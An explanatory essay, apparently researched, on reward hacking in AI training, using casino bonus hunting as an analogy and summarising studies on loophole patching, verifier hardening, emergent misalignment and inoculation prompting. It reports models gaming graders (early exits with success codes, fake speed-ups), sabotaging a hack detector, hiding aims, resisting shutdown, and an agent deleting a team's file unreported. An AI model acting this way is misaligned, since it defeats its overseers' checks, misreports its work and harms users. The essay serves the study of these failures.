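Operators usually fixed an offer by banning the latest exploit and keeping the rest of the terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, predicted that this approach would fail with capable AI systems. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website where he published many of his ideas, explains why. If designers penalise a system's best option, the system will probably switch to the most similar option that avoids the penalty.

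The article imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It then considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and advertising it. Each penalty works until the system becomes capable enough to find another option.

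The system in this story uses drugs only as a means to its goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that a behaviour the designers want to ban probably had a high value under the system's original goal, so similar behaviours are likely to have a high value too. Bonus hunters who switch to blackjack when a casino makes a bonus unprofitable at roulette are also looking for the next best way to reach the same goal.

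Arbital gives three conditions for the prediction:

- The system searches for actions that lead to a goal, so that when one route closes it looks for others.
- It has too many options for the designers to describe all the relevant ones.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a designer who bans the centre square can easily check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless list of prohibited moves.

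A rule can therefore last if it covers everything that matters to the person looking for a loophole. Game weightings based on the house edge cover every casino game for customers who complete the wagering requirement, but not for those who make a few huge bets and often go broke before completing it. Arbital recommends listing the strategies that a system may use instead of those it may not. A casino does this when it names the games that count towards a bonus. But then the system can't use a good strategy that nobody thought to list.

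A commenter on the article, whom its author calls Paul, agreed that "maximise X, but not by doing Y" was a hopeless design. He expected sensible developers to see this and build something else, so he did not regard the problem as a serious prediction about future AI. The author suspected that the alternatives would also end up maximising something over a huge range of options. They disagreed about what developers would build, which argument alone can't settle. Researchers tested the prediction on trained AI systems in 2025 and 2026.

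### When an imperfect reward is good enough

Most of these results concern what can go wrong if somebody searches hard enough. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking, because their definition also counts policies that training would never produce. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and score badly for it, but that is no reason to worry about the dishwashing reward. They also cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for several environments, and training on these rewards led to hacking in five of the nine settings.

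Under a looser definition, a proxy is hackable if the best policy under it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes this definition to Laidlaw and colleagues, who published it in 2024. It applies only when the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy. Suppose the cleaning robot currently cleans each room half the time, for an average true value of 1.5. If it instead maximises the reward for the attic and the bedroom, it cleans at least those two rooms, so the owner gets at least 2. The proxy is hackable under the stricter definition, but maximising it still improves the result.

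Some mismatches between reward and goal may be deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A reward that looks foolish against one goal may make sense once the other is considered.

A promotion with a loophole can also stay profitable if most customers ignore the loophole. In the first roulette example, each hunter cost the operator £23 and a regular brought in about £292 over a year, so the operator would lose money only if hunters made up more than about 93% of new customers.

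AI developers can't rely on such a majority. Training pushes one system towards whatever scores highest, and if it learns to exploit a loophole, every copy may do the same.

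## Patching loopholes in AI training and tests, 2025 and 2026

AI researchers can run many rounds of exploits and patches in a few days and measure the results, whereas casinos needed years to see how bonus hunters would respond to new terms. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model under written rules that became stricter each time the model found a loophole. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues had language models attack and repair the programs that grade coding tasks, and measured how much honest work the repaired programs rejected.

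### Rules that grow after each exploit

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations and contracts, covering subjects such as airline tickets, credit cards and drug patents, as they stood before known loopholes were closed. Another 20 describe invented institutions with planted loopholes. The remaining 20 move those institutions into fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real regulations should help less.

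Each system has a text of rules, a scoring scheme, and a hidden list of actions and their effects. In a social media system, for example, content that reaches its audience earns 20 points and a suspended account costs 100. The instructions ask the model for a high score and never mention loopholes. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second language model, acting as the simulator, translates each plan into actions from the hidden list, works out their effects and calculates a score.
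3. Plans that break an existing patch earn nothing. The others earn more the higher they rank among the six, plus half a point for beating the best score so far.
4. Training makes the better-rewarded plans more likely.
5. A language model writes a new rule against each successful exploit and adds it to the text for the next round.

Most runs lasted ten rounds. The researchers then compared the plans with weaknesses that real amendments had later closed, and the trained model had found 61.25% of them. In the drug patent system, the patches written in response to its exploits followed the order of the real reforms. They began with a change the United States made by law in 2003, continued with one from a 2013 court ruling, and ended with restrictions that Congress has considered but not passed.

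Regulators often respond to a loophole by raising the fine. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by multiplying every penalty in the scoring schemes by up to 20 while leaving the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of loopholes found.

A larger penalty for account suspension can give a model more reason to be careful without making an exploit unprofitable. Suppose an exploit gains 300 points and carries a 10% chance of suspension. It is worth 290 points on average if the penalty is 100 points, and 100 points if the penalty is 2,000. A more careful version with a 1% chance of suspension is worth 299 points under the lower penalty and 280 under the higher one. Being careful therefore gains the model 9 points under the lower penalty and 180 under the higher one.

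### Patching the wording or the mechanism

Suppose a casino finds customers meeting a wagering requirement with equal bets on red and black, and bans that combination. The ban covers only one version of the exploit, so customers can switch to odd and even, which cancel out in the same way. The casino could patch the mechanism by counting only the difference between opposing bets as turnover, so that £10 on each side would count as nothing, whatever the bets were on.

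Many of the automatically written patches in the simulated rule systems were narrow. Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical systems to 100 rounds, numbered from zero in the table.

| Rule system | Exploits found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
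| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

In the credit card system, later plans used the same underlying exploit but were reworded to comply with the patches, which broadly fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. The same happened with drug patents. New exploits kept appearing throughout the 100 rounds.

The patches did make exploits less valuable. The credit card system's best score came in round 1, and nothing in the next 98 rounds matched it. By the end its pass rate was 0%, which presumably means no plan in the last round satisfied all 32 patches. Either the patches had removed most of the profit from cheating, or they had made the rules so strict that almost no plan could comply. Liu and colleagues measured exploits but didn't test whether an honest cardholder's plan would still pass, so the experiment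 doesn't show which.

### How much the training added

Testing whether training leads a model to discover loopholes requires comparing it with the same model before training. Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans per system. The first sampled 60 plans from the untrained model. The second showed that model the growing list of patches but did not train it. The third made new plans by combining and altering the best earlier ones.

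| Method | Historical systems | Invented systems | Fictional systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with the patches shown | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Breeding plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The untrained model found most of the loopholes that the trained one did. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments for each historical system, or 320 in total. If so, training found 196 loopholes and plain sampling found 172. Training came slightly behind breeding on the invented systems and well behind plain sampling on the fictional ones.

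The result on historical systems may partly reflect memory, since the loopholes and their remedies are public and the model had probably read about many of them. Some evidence suggests that it also learned something more general. A version trained only on the historical systems found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than versions trained directly on the systems containing them. However, that figure is inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions.

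Training made a bigger difference to how far the model pushed an exploit. In the social media system, prompting with the patches reached a top score of 720, and training reached about 25 times that score.

All these scores depend on language models, because one model simulated each institution and also judged which plans matched which amendments. The judge's decisions were the same as human reviewers' on 93 of 100 plan-and-amendment pairs, and reviewers accepted 89.8% of the sampled actions that the simulator had inferred from plans. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they can't show that a real airline or bank would respond as the simulator did. The matching also favors plans that mention many things. One airline plan, which reads like a list of money-saving tips, received credit for nine of the ten amendments.

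### Attacker, patcher and solver

Zhong and colleagues studied loopholes in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Developers use similar tasks for training, with the verifier's result as the reward. The researchers took 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass each task without doing the work, and did not show them the verifier's code.

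At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In one, the names of the test files gave away the right answers, so the model ignored the files' contents. A language model decided which passes were cheating, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 49 of the tasks by hand. In October, much of the same team published *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which gave the audit's result as 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both figures describe what models can do when told to cheat, which may be much more than they would do unasked.

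Many tasks had several unrelated loopholes, so closing one achieved little. The June team automated the repairs with three roles. An attacker gets up to three tries to earn full marks dishonestly. If it succeeds, a patcher studies the attack and edits the verifier or the surrounding setup. The patch stays only if a solver then passes the task honestly; otherwise the system discards it and shows the patcher what went wrong. The cycle ends after ten rounds of attack or when the attacker fails three times in a row.

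Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, both to attack the verifiers and to patch them. To compensate for its weakness, they let it read the verifiers' code. They then tested the repaired verifiers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a verifier has to withstand models that don't exist yet.

This helped it find loopholes that guessing missed. One benchmark, KernelBench, asks for programs that run quickly on graphics chips and scores them by

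speed-up = running time of the reference program / running time of the submitted program.

An attacker that could read this formula slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers without access to the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts at the same task.

### Perfect security at the cost of all honest work

KernelBench was well suited to automated repair because its 100 basic tasks use the same verifier. A loophole in the timing of one task exists in all of them, and the same patch applies to all of them. Zhong and colleagues kept a shared collection of patches that every task's patcher could add to and copy from. It grew to 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for the task they tested contained changes discovered on 13 other tasks and none discovered on that task itself.

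To test it, they collected 15 exploits that others had already documented and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each about nine times. They also told the model to cheat without giving it any hints. In the table, a "relaxed" version is one where the patcher loosened two checks after seeing an honest solution that those checks had rejected.

| Version of the verifier | Documented exploits that worked | Attacks without hints that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
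|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as patched | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final round, as patched | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final patched verifier stopped every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution. To save money, the researchers had checked patches against a single stored reference solution instead of asking a model to solve the task again. The task's instructions recommended the standard method for submitting custom code, but the reference solution didn't use it. The reference therefore still passed when a patch blocked that method, and nobody noticed the problem.

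The round 5 results show why attack rates alone can mislead. Those patches worked largely by blocking everything, and once they let honest work through, most of the attacks worked again. By the final round, the patches could block attacks while letting honest work through. In round 11 the patcher found and fixed a faulty check, but two rounds later it copied the faulty version back from the shared collection, which spread this mistake as efficiently as it spread good patches.

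The drop from 62% to 0% also doesn't show how well the patches would withstand attacks designed to get around them. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same ones against every version of the verifier. Similarly, a bookmaker would learn little about its new bonus terms by testing them only against the methods people used to exploit the old ones.

### Patching more varied tasks

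Terminal Bench, the other benchmark in the June study, covers a wide range of command-line work, so patches transfer less well between tasks. This time, a model attempted each task honestly after every patch. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for documented exploits and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints.

The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, to repair a statistical program, the patcher added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The test caught programs that only appeared to work, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different, legitimate formula. The solver check guaranteed only that at least one honest solution could pass, so it did not prevent the patcher from excluding others.

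The researchers repeated the experiment without the shared patches, and again with an attacker that couldn't read the verifier. The table combines the starting results of all three runs, so its starting figures differ slightly from those above.

| Repair method | Documented exploits that worked | Attacks without hints that worked | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
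| Full method | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| No shared patches | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Attacker can't read the verifier | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |

The full method gave the best protection but also rejected honest work most often. When the attacker couldn't read the verifier, patching seems to have made documented exploits more successful. Excluding cases in which the attacker had solved the task, Zhong and colleagues found that the exploits' success rate rose from 42.9% before patching to 50.7% after. Most of these exploits tamper with programs that the verifier relies on, and the patches had added more such programs.

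Whether the full method is a good bargain for training depends on how often the model cheats. Suppose it cheats in one attempt out of five, at the success rates from the main run. Before patching, cheating earns about 11% of all rewards, since

(0.2 × 0.392) / (0.2 × 0.392 + 0.8 × 0.761) = 0.114.

After patching, it earns 6%, while the number of rewards for honest work falls by about 14%. These averages don't show where the danger is greatest, which is on tasks the model can't yet do honestly. On such a task, an exploit that works one time in six is the model's only source of reward, so training will reinforce the exploit.

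Some loopholes leave no evidence for a verifier to detect. One Terminal Bench task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Bookmakers similarly cannot see the hedging bets that customers place on an exchange. The remedy is to redesign the environment so that the difference is visible, or to stop using the task.

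### Moving the verifier out of reach

In the June experiments, models worked in the same environment where the verifier later ran, and the documented Terminal Bench exploits took advantage of this. Zeng and colleagues first moved the verifier to a separate environment and copied over only the files it needed to mark. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a newer but still relatively weak model. The table shows the results when the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked or tried to solve 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

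| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks without hints | Documented exploits | Attackers who could read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate verifier, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repairs, no separate verifier | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier was far more effective against documented exploits than up to 15 rounds of individual repairs. It removed the mechanism these exploits shared, whichever program they tampered with, without losing any honest work.

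It gave almost no protection against attackers who could read the verifier, because they could submit answers that passed its checks without doing the task. Repairs helped more against these attackers, reducing their success rate by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds but by only 4 in the last five. After the last round, at least one of three such attacks still succeeded on 72% of the tasks.

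A KernelBench task in the same study shows how a patch can move from blocking the wording of an exploit to blocking the method behind it. The verifier checked a program's answers and then timed it separately. The attacker submitted a program that calculated correctly during the check and returned worthless results during the timing. The patcher then added a check on the timed results. The timed runs all used the same input, so the attacker's next program calculated the answer once and reused it. The next patch supplied a new input for every run, so the program had to do the work each time it was timed. Three further attacks failed, and the process stopped.

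On KernelBench as a whole, Opus 5's success rate without hints fell from 93.1% to zero, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the repaired verifier. A model in training usually can't read the verifier, but it receives a reward after each of many attempts and can gradually learn what the verifier accepts. Its situation is between these two conditions, so the zero understates how often attacks would succeed in training.

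Zeng and colleagues' patches rejected much less honest work than the June team's, because each patch had to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejected patches that changed what the task required. The patched verifier had to accept every honest solution in a stored collection. A solver then had to complete the task from the original instructions, without access to earlier solutions. Without these checks, the share of honest solutions accepted on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%, while attacks succeeded only slightly less often.

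The fresh attempt revealed errors that the stored solutions had not. In an image classification task, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one that needed an additional file. The patcher then allowed the file while keeping the protection against the attack. The whole process cost about $1.45 in model fees per Terminal Bench task, so expense is unlikely to deter developers.

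### Repairs that failed when run

Another way to close a loophole is to add tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task comes with a reference fix written by the software's developers. A useful new test must accept the reference fix and reject the exploit, which anyone can check by running the test on both.

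Rajan had a language model write such tests for tasks with suspected loopholes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference fix. Some had simple programming errors, and others required the opposite of what the software was supposed to do. Using these tests in training would have penalised correct work.

Using another language model to judge the repairs didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the model rated seven of eight tasks with loopholes as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Across four versions of the experiment, 61 of the model's judgements that a test blocked an exploit could be checked by running the tests, and 31 were correct. The first version of the paper, in June, relied on such judgements and reported that nine of 11 tasks had been repaired. Rajan corrected this after running the tests.

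Later repairs, each confirmed by running it, were much more successful. Rajan checked 5,016 attempted fixes that had passed their tests and that other researchers had used to train a coding model. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes and, for 290 of them, produced a test that rejected the wrong fix and accepted the reference fix. Language models judged which fixes were wrong, without human review, so the count of 324 is less certain than the repairs.

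People also miss loopholes when they repair tests. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found loopholes in 23. How many loopholes are found depends heavily on the attacker. On SWE-bench Verified, one model found loopholes in 22% of 49 tasks and a newer one in 58%, though both had seen part of the reference fix. Without seeing it, the newer model found loopholes in 32%.

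Estimates of how often models exploit such loopholes in practice vary even more. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The audits used different models and different standards of proof, and Rajan describes 0.9% as a minimum.

It is also unclear how much imperfect tests harm training. Rajan cites an experiment by Zhang on short programming problems, in which training with leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points. However, a team that strengthened the tests in several larger training sets reported improvements. Both results concern how well the models program, not whether they became more inclined to cheat.

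### Patching a live training run

Training can magnify an exploit that starts out uncommon. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models copied leaked answers in 12.33% of attempts at one set of coding tasks. These attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. An attempt that used a leak was therefore

(0.4284 / 0.1233) / (0.5716 / 0.8767) = 5.3

times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. With further training, copying would probably have spread. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from changes.

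Developers who can't close every loophole at once might start with those a model is most likely to find during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Which exploit came to dominate depended on how often the judge accepted it and how often the model tried it. In five of the 12 main runs, the dominant exploit was neither the one accepted most often nor the one tried most often.

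How often an exploit is rewarded depends on how often the model tries it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If the model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it is rewarded about nine times in 10,000 attempts. If the model tries another exploit in 2% of attempts and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, it is rewarded about 60 times in 10,000. A developer who patched only the judge's worst errors would leave the second, more dangerous loophole open.

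*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how the developers searched for loopholes and patched them before a large training run. For many coding tasks, the correct fix was already public or had left traces in the files. The developers deleted these traces, blocked internet access and had a model look for remaining exploits. It found many that they had missed. They patched these and repeated the process, finding further weaknesses over repeated rounds, until the model could no longer find a working exploit in any of the tasks.

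The developers didn't take this as proof that the tasks were safe, because the model might learn new exploits as it trained. They continued to inspect its work, and on certain coding tasks a grading model cancelled the reward for any attempt it confirmed had used a leaked answer. Confirmed exploits, which exclude any that the inspections missed, stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. Each training batch had about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be 250 exploits. The low rate cannot be attributed entirely to the patches, because the developers had earlier trained the model on examples in which it recognised an attempt to cheat and corrected itself.

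## Changing the model instead of the rule, 2025 and 2026

An AI developer can change the model that finds the loopholes, so that it does the intended work even when a loophole would earn more reward. A bookmaker can reword the offer or restrict the account, but it cannot make a bonus hunter want to gamble. Restrictions only select among customers who already have their own motives.

### What a trainer can do that an operator can't

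The developer also sees far more than a bookmaker, which has no record of the hedging bets customers place on an exchange. The developer can record every attempt the model makes in training, including the failures and often the model's written reasoning, and can discard an attempt before the model learns from it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reward hack but never demonstrated it. This training alone could increase or decrease the models' own reward hacking. The researchers called the work preliminary.

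Rewarding an exploit during training also changes the model itself. Gambling promotions don't carry this risk, because paying a bonus hunter doesn't change the bookmaker's other customers.

A simplified calculation shows how fast a rewarded exploit can take over. Suppose each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to how often it earns the reward. An exploit succeeds with probability e, honest work succeeds with probability h, and the trainer catches a share d of the successful exploits and cancels their reward. Then

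new odds of exploiting = old odds × e(1 − d)/h.

A model might use an exploit that always succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and otherwise work honestly and succeed a quarter of the time. If nobody checks, the odds of it using the exploit quadruple each round. The exploit's share of attempts rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and then 91%.

The exploit dies out only if d is greater than 1 − h/e, which is 75% here. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds 2% of the time, the trainer has to catch more than 98% of exploits.

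Suppose the trainer catches the obvious exploit every time, but the checks always miss a subtler version that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts. By the seventh round, the subtle version is more common than honest work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, warned in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor can't see. METR suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring program, without punishing the model.

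### What else a model learns from an exploit

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks could change a model's behaviour elsewhere. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that goes against what the developers want, and "emergent" means that nobody trained the model to behave that way.

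The researchers started with a model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They told it about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. One way was to end the test program early with a code that signals success, so that no test could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these methods.

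The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to score worse on every test of misalignment. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as they should have been. This differs from bonus abuse, because nobody would expect a matched bettor who collects a free bet to start sabotaging the bookmaker's fraud department.

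MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, in which it learns from people's ratings of its answers in conversation. It behaved well in conversations afterwards but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Three remedies did work:

- preventing the model from learning to cheat in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
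- telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable

The experiment shows that the kind of training developers use can have this effect. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), had tested whether harmless exploits could have similar effects. The researchers wrote more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained several models to imitate the examples, without rewards. The models went on to cheat on other kinds of task, and chose less knowledgeable graders when they could. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also fantasised about ruling as a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid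 being shut down. Taylor and colleagues regarded this as preliminary evidence, because real training uses longer tasks and different methods.

A separate study, *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, measured whether cheating spreads from tasks where it does little harm to tasks where it does serious harm. Training models to cheat on the low-harm tasks raised successful cheating from 28% to 78% on the high-harm ones. Training only on tasks without oversight raised successful cheating from 23% to 50% on tasks where cheating required evading oversight. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably helped the cheating spread.

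These results don't prove that cheating itself corrupts a model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of bad intent and shifts its character to match. If so, an exploit does wider damage when the model treats it as evidence of what kind of assistant it is.

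### Inoculation prompting

If the damage comes from how a model interprets an exploit, developers might prevent it by changing the interpretation. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. A model that cheats after such an instruction is doing as it was told, so the training does less to teach it to cheat unasked. Developers remove the instruction before people use the model.

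MacDiarmid and colleagues found that changing one line of the training instructions in this way reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts during training. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude.

Inoculation has no counterpart in gambling. If a bookmaker announced that matched betting was welcome, it would pay out at least as much as before. Inoculation also leaves the exploit and its reward in place, and changes only what the model learns from them.

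Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently of Tan's team, and the two groups agreed on a name for it. In one experiment, Wichers's team trained a small model on coding answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training examples. They then had the model write new answers without the instructions and checked those answers against two hidden tests.

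With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned correct syntax and the habit of following instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in another programming language, were much less effective, so the improvement did not come only from using different instructions in training and in use.

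The technique also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but "respond as if" worked far less well. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases.

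Tan and colleagues tried to remove broad misalignment instead of a particular exploit. They told models during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced the misalignment caused by three sets of examples, one of which contained reward hacks. They explain that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. However, the models kept the narrow habit that the examples taught, so a model trained on the reward hacks would still cheat even if it no longer talked about harming people.

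The method has other limits, several of which Wichers and colleagues reported. Developers have to know about an exploit before they can write an instruction that covers it, so they still have to do much of the searching that patching requires. Protection seemed to weaken with longer training in two of the four settings, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues tested only training by imitation, so the evidence that inoculation works with reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid's team.

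*Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes a more serious criticism. It repeated the "malicious, evil assistant" experiment with GPT-4.1, using examples of insecure code, and found that the inoculated model was still misaligned under several background instructions, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues had also found that some instructions brought the misalignment back, including "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training. Inoculation may therefore leave some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and a developer who tested only ordinary contexts would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

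### How often models cheat

METR reported in 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring program.

In one case, o3's task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the timer from waiting for the work to finish. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, and this made almost no difference.

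METR's tests did not reward the model, since its scores there played no part in training. A bonus hunter ignores offers that pay nothing, but a model that learned to cheat in training may keep cheating after the rewards stop.

By July 2026, instructions had more effect but were still unreliable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut cheating across all runs from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them. Models also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

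The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
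| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. Gray Swan therefore counts harmful shortcuts as well as attacks on a scoring program, so its rates are not directly comparable with METR's.

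All such rates depend on how researchers detect cheating. METR used a language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs, checked those runs by hand, and thought it might have missed many cases. NIST, the American standards agency, says its counts show what its detection tool found and are not absolute measures of any model's behaviour. To get around this problem, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can tell when a model uses one, but this measures only the use of the planted loopholes.

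### What the gaps between models can show

The differences at the top of Gray Swan's table are small compared with the uncertainty. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or almost as often as Gemini 4 Neon. An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

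The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. The rates of two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so training models with rewards does not inevitably produce high rates. But the table doesn't show what the developers did differently. They may have patched more loopholes in training, used inoculation, added safety training or started from a different model. The inoculation experiments changed only one thing, whereas a better-behaved model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways.

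Outsiders have little evidence to judge by. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions why GPT-6 Astra should be much better aligned than Sol, which OpenAI had released less than two months earlier. If the company trained both models in similar ways, it would have had to use new techniques to correct serious reward hacking in a short time. The argument is partly speculative because it assumes that the training was similar.

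A low rate can also have more than one cause within the model. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it does what it thinks its grader will reward. If such a model believed that a test penalised cheating, it would behave just like an honest one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

One such setting is a team of agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 such agents, built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the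 others.

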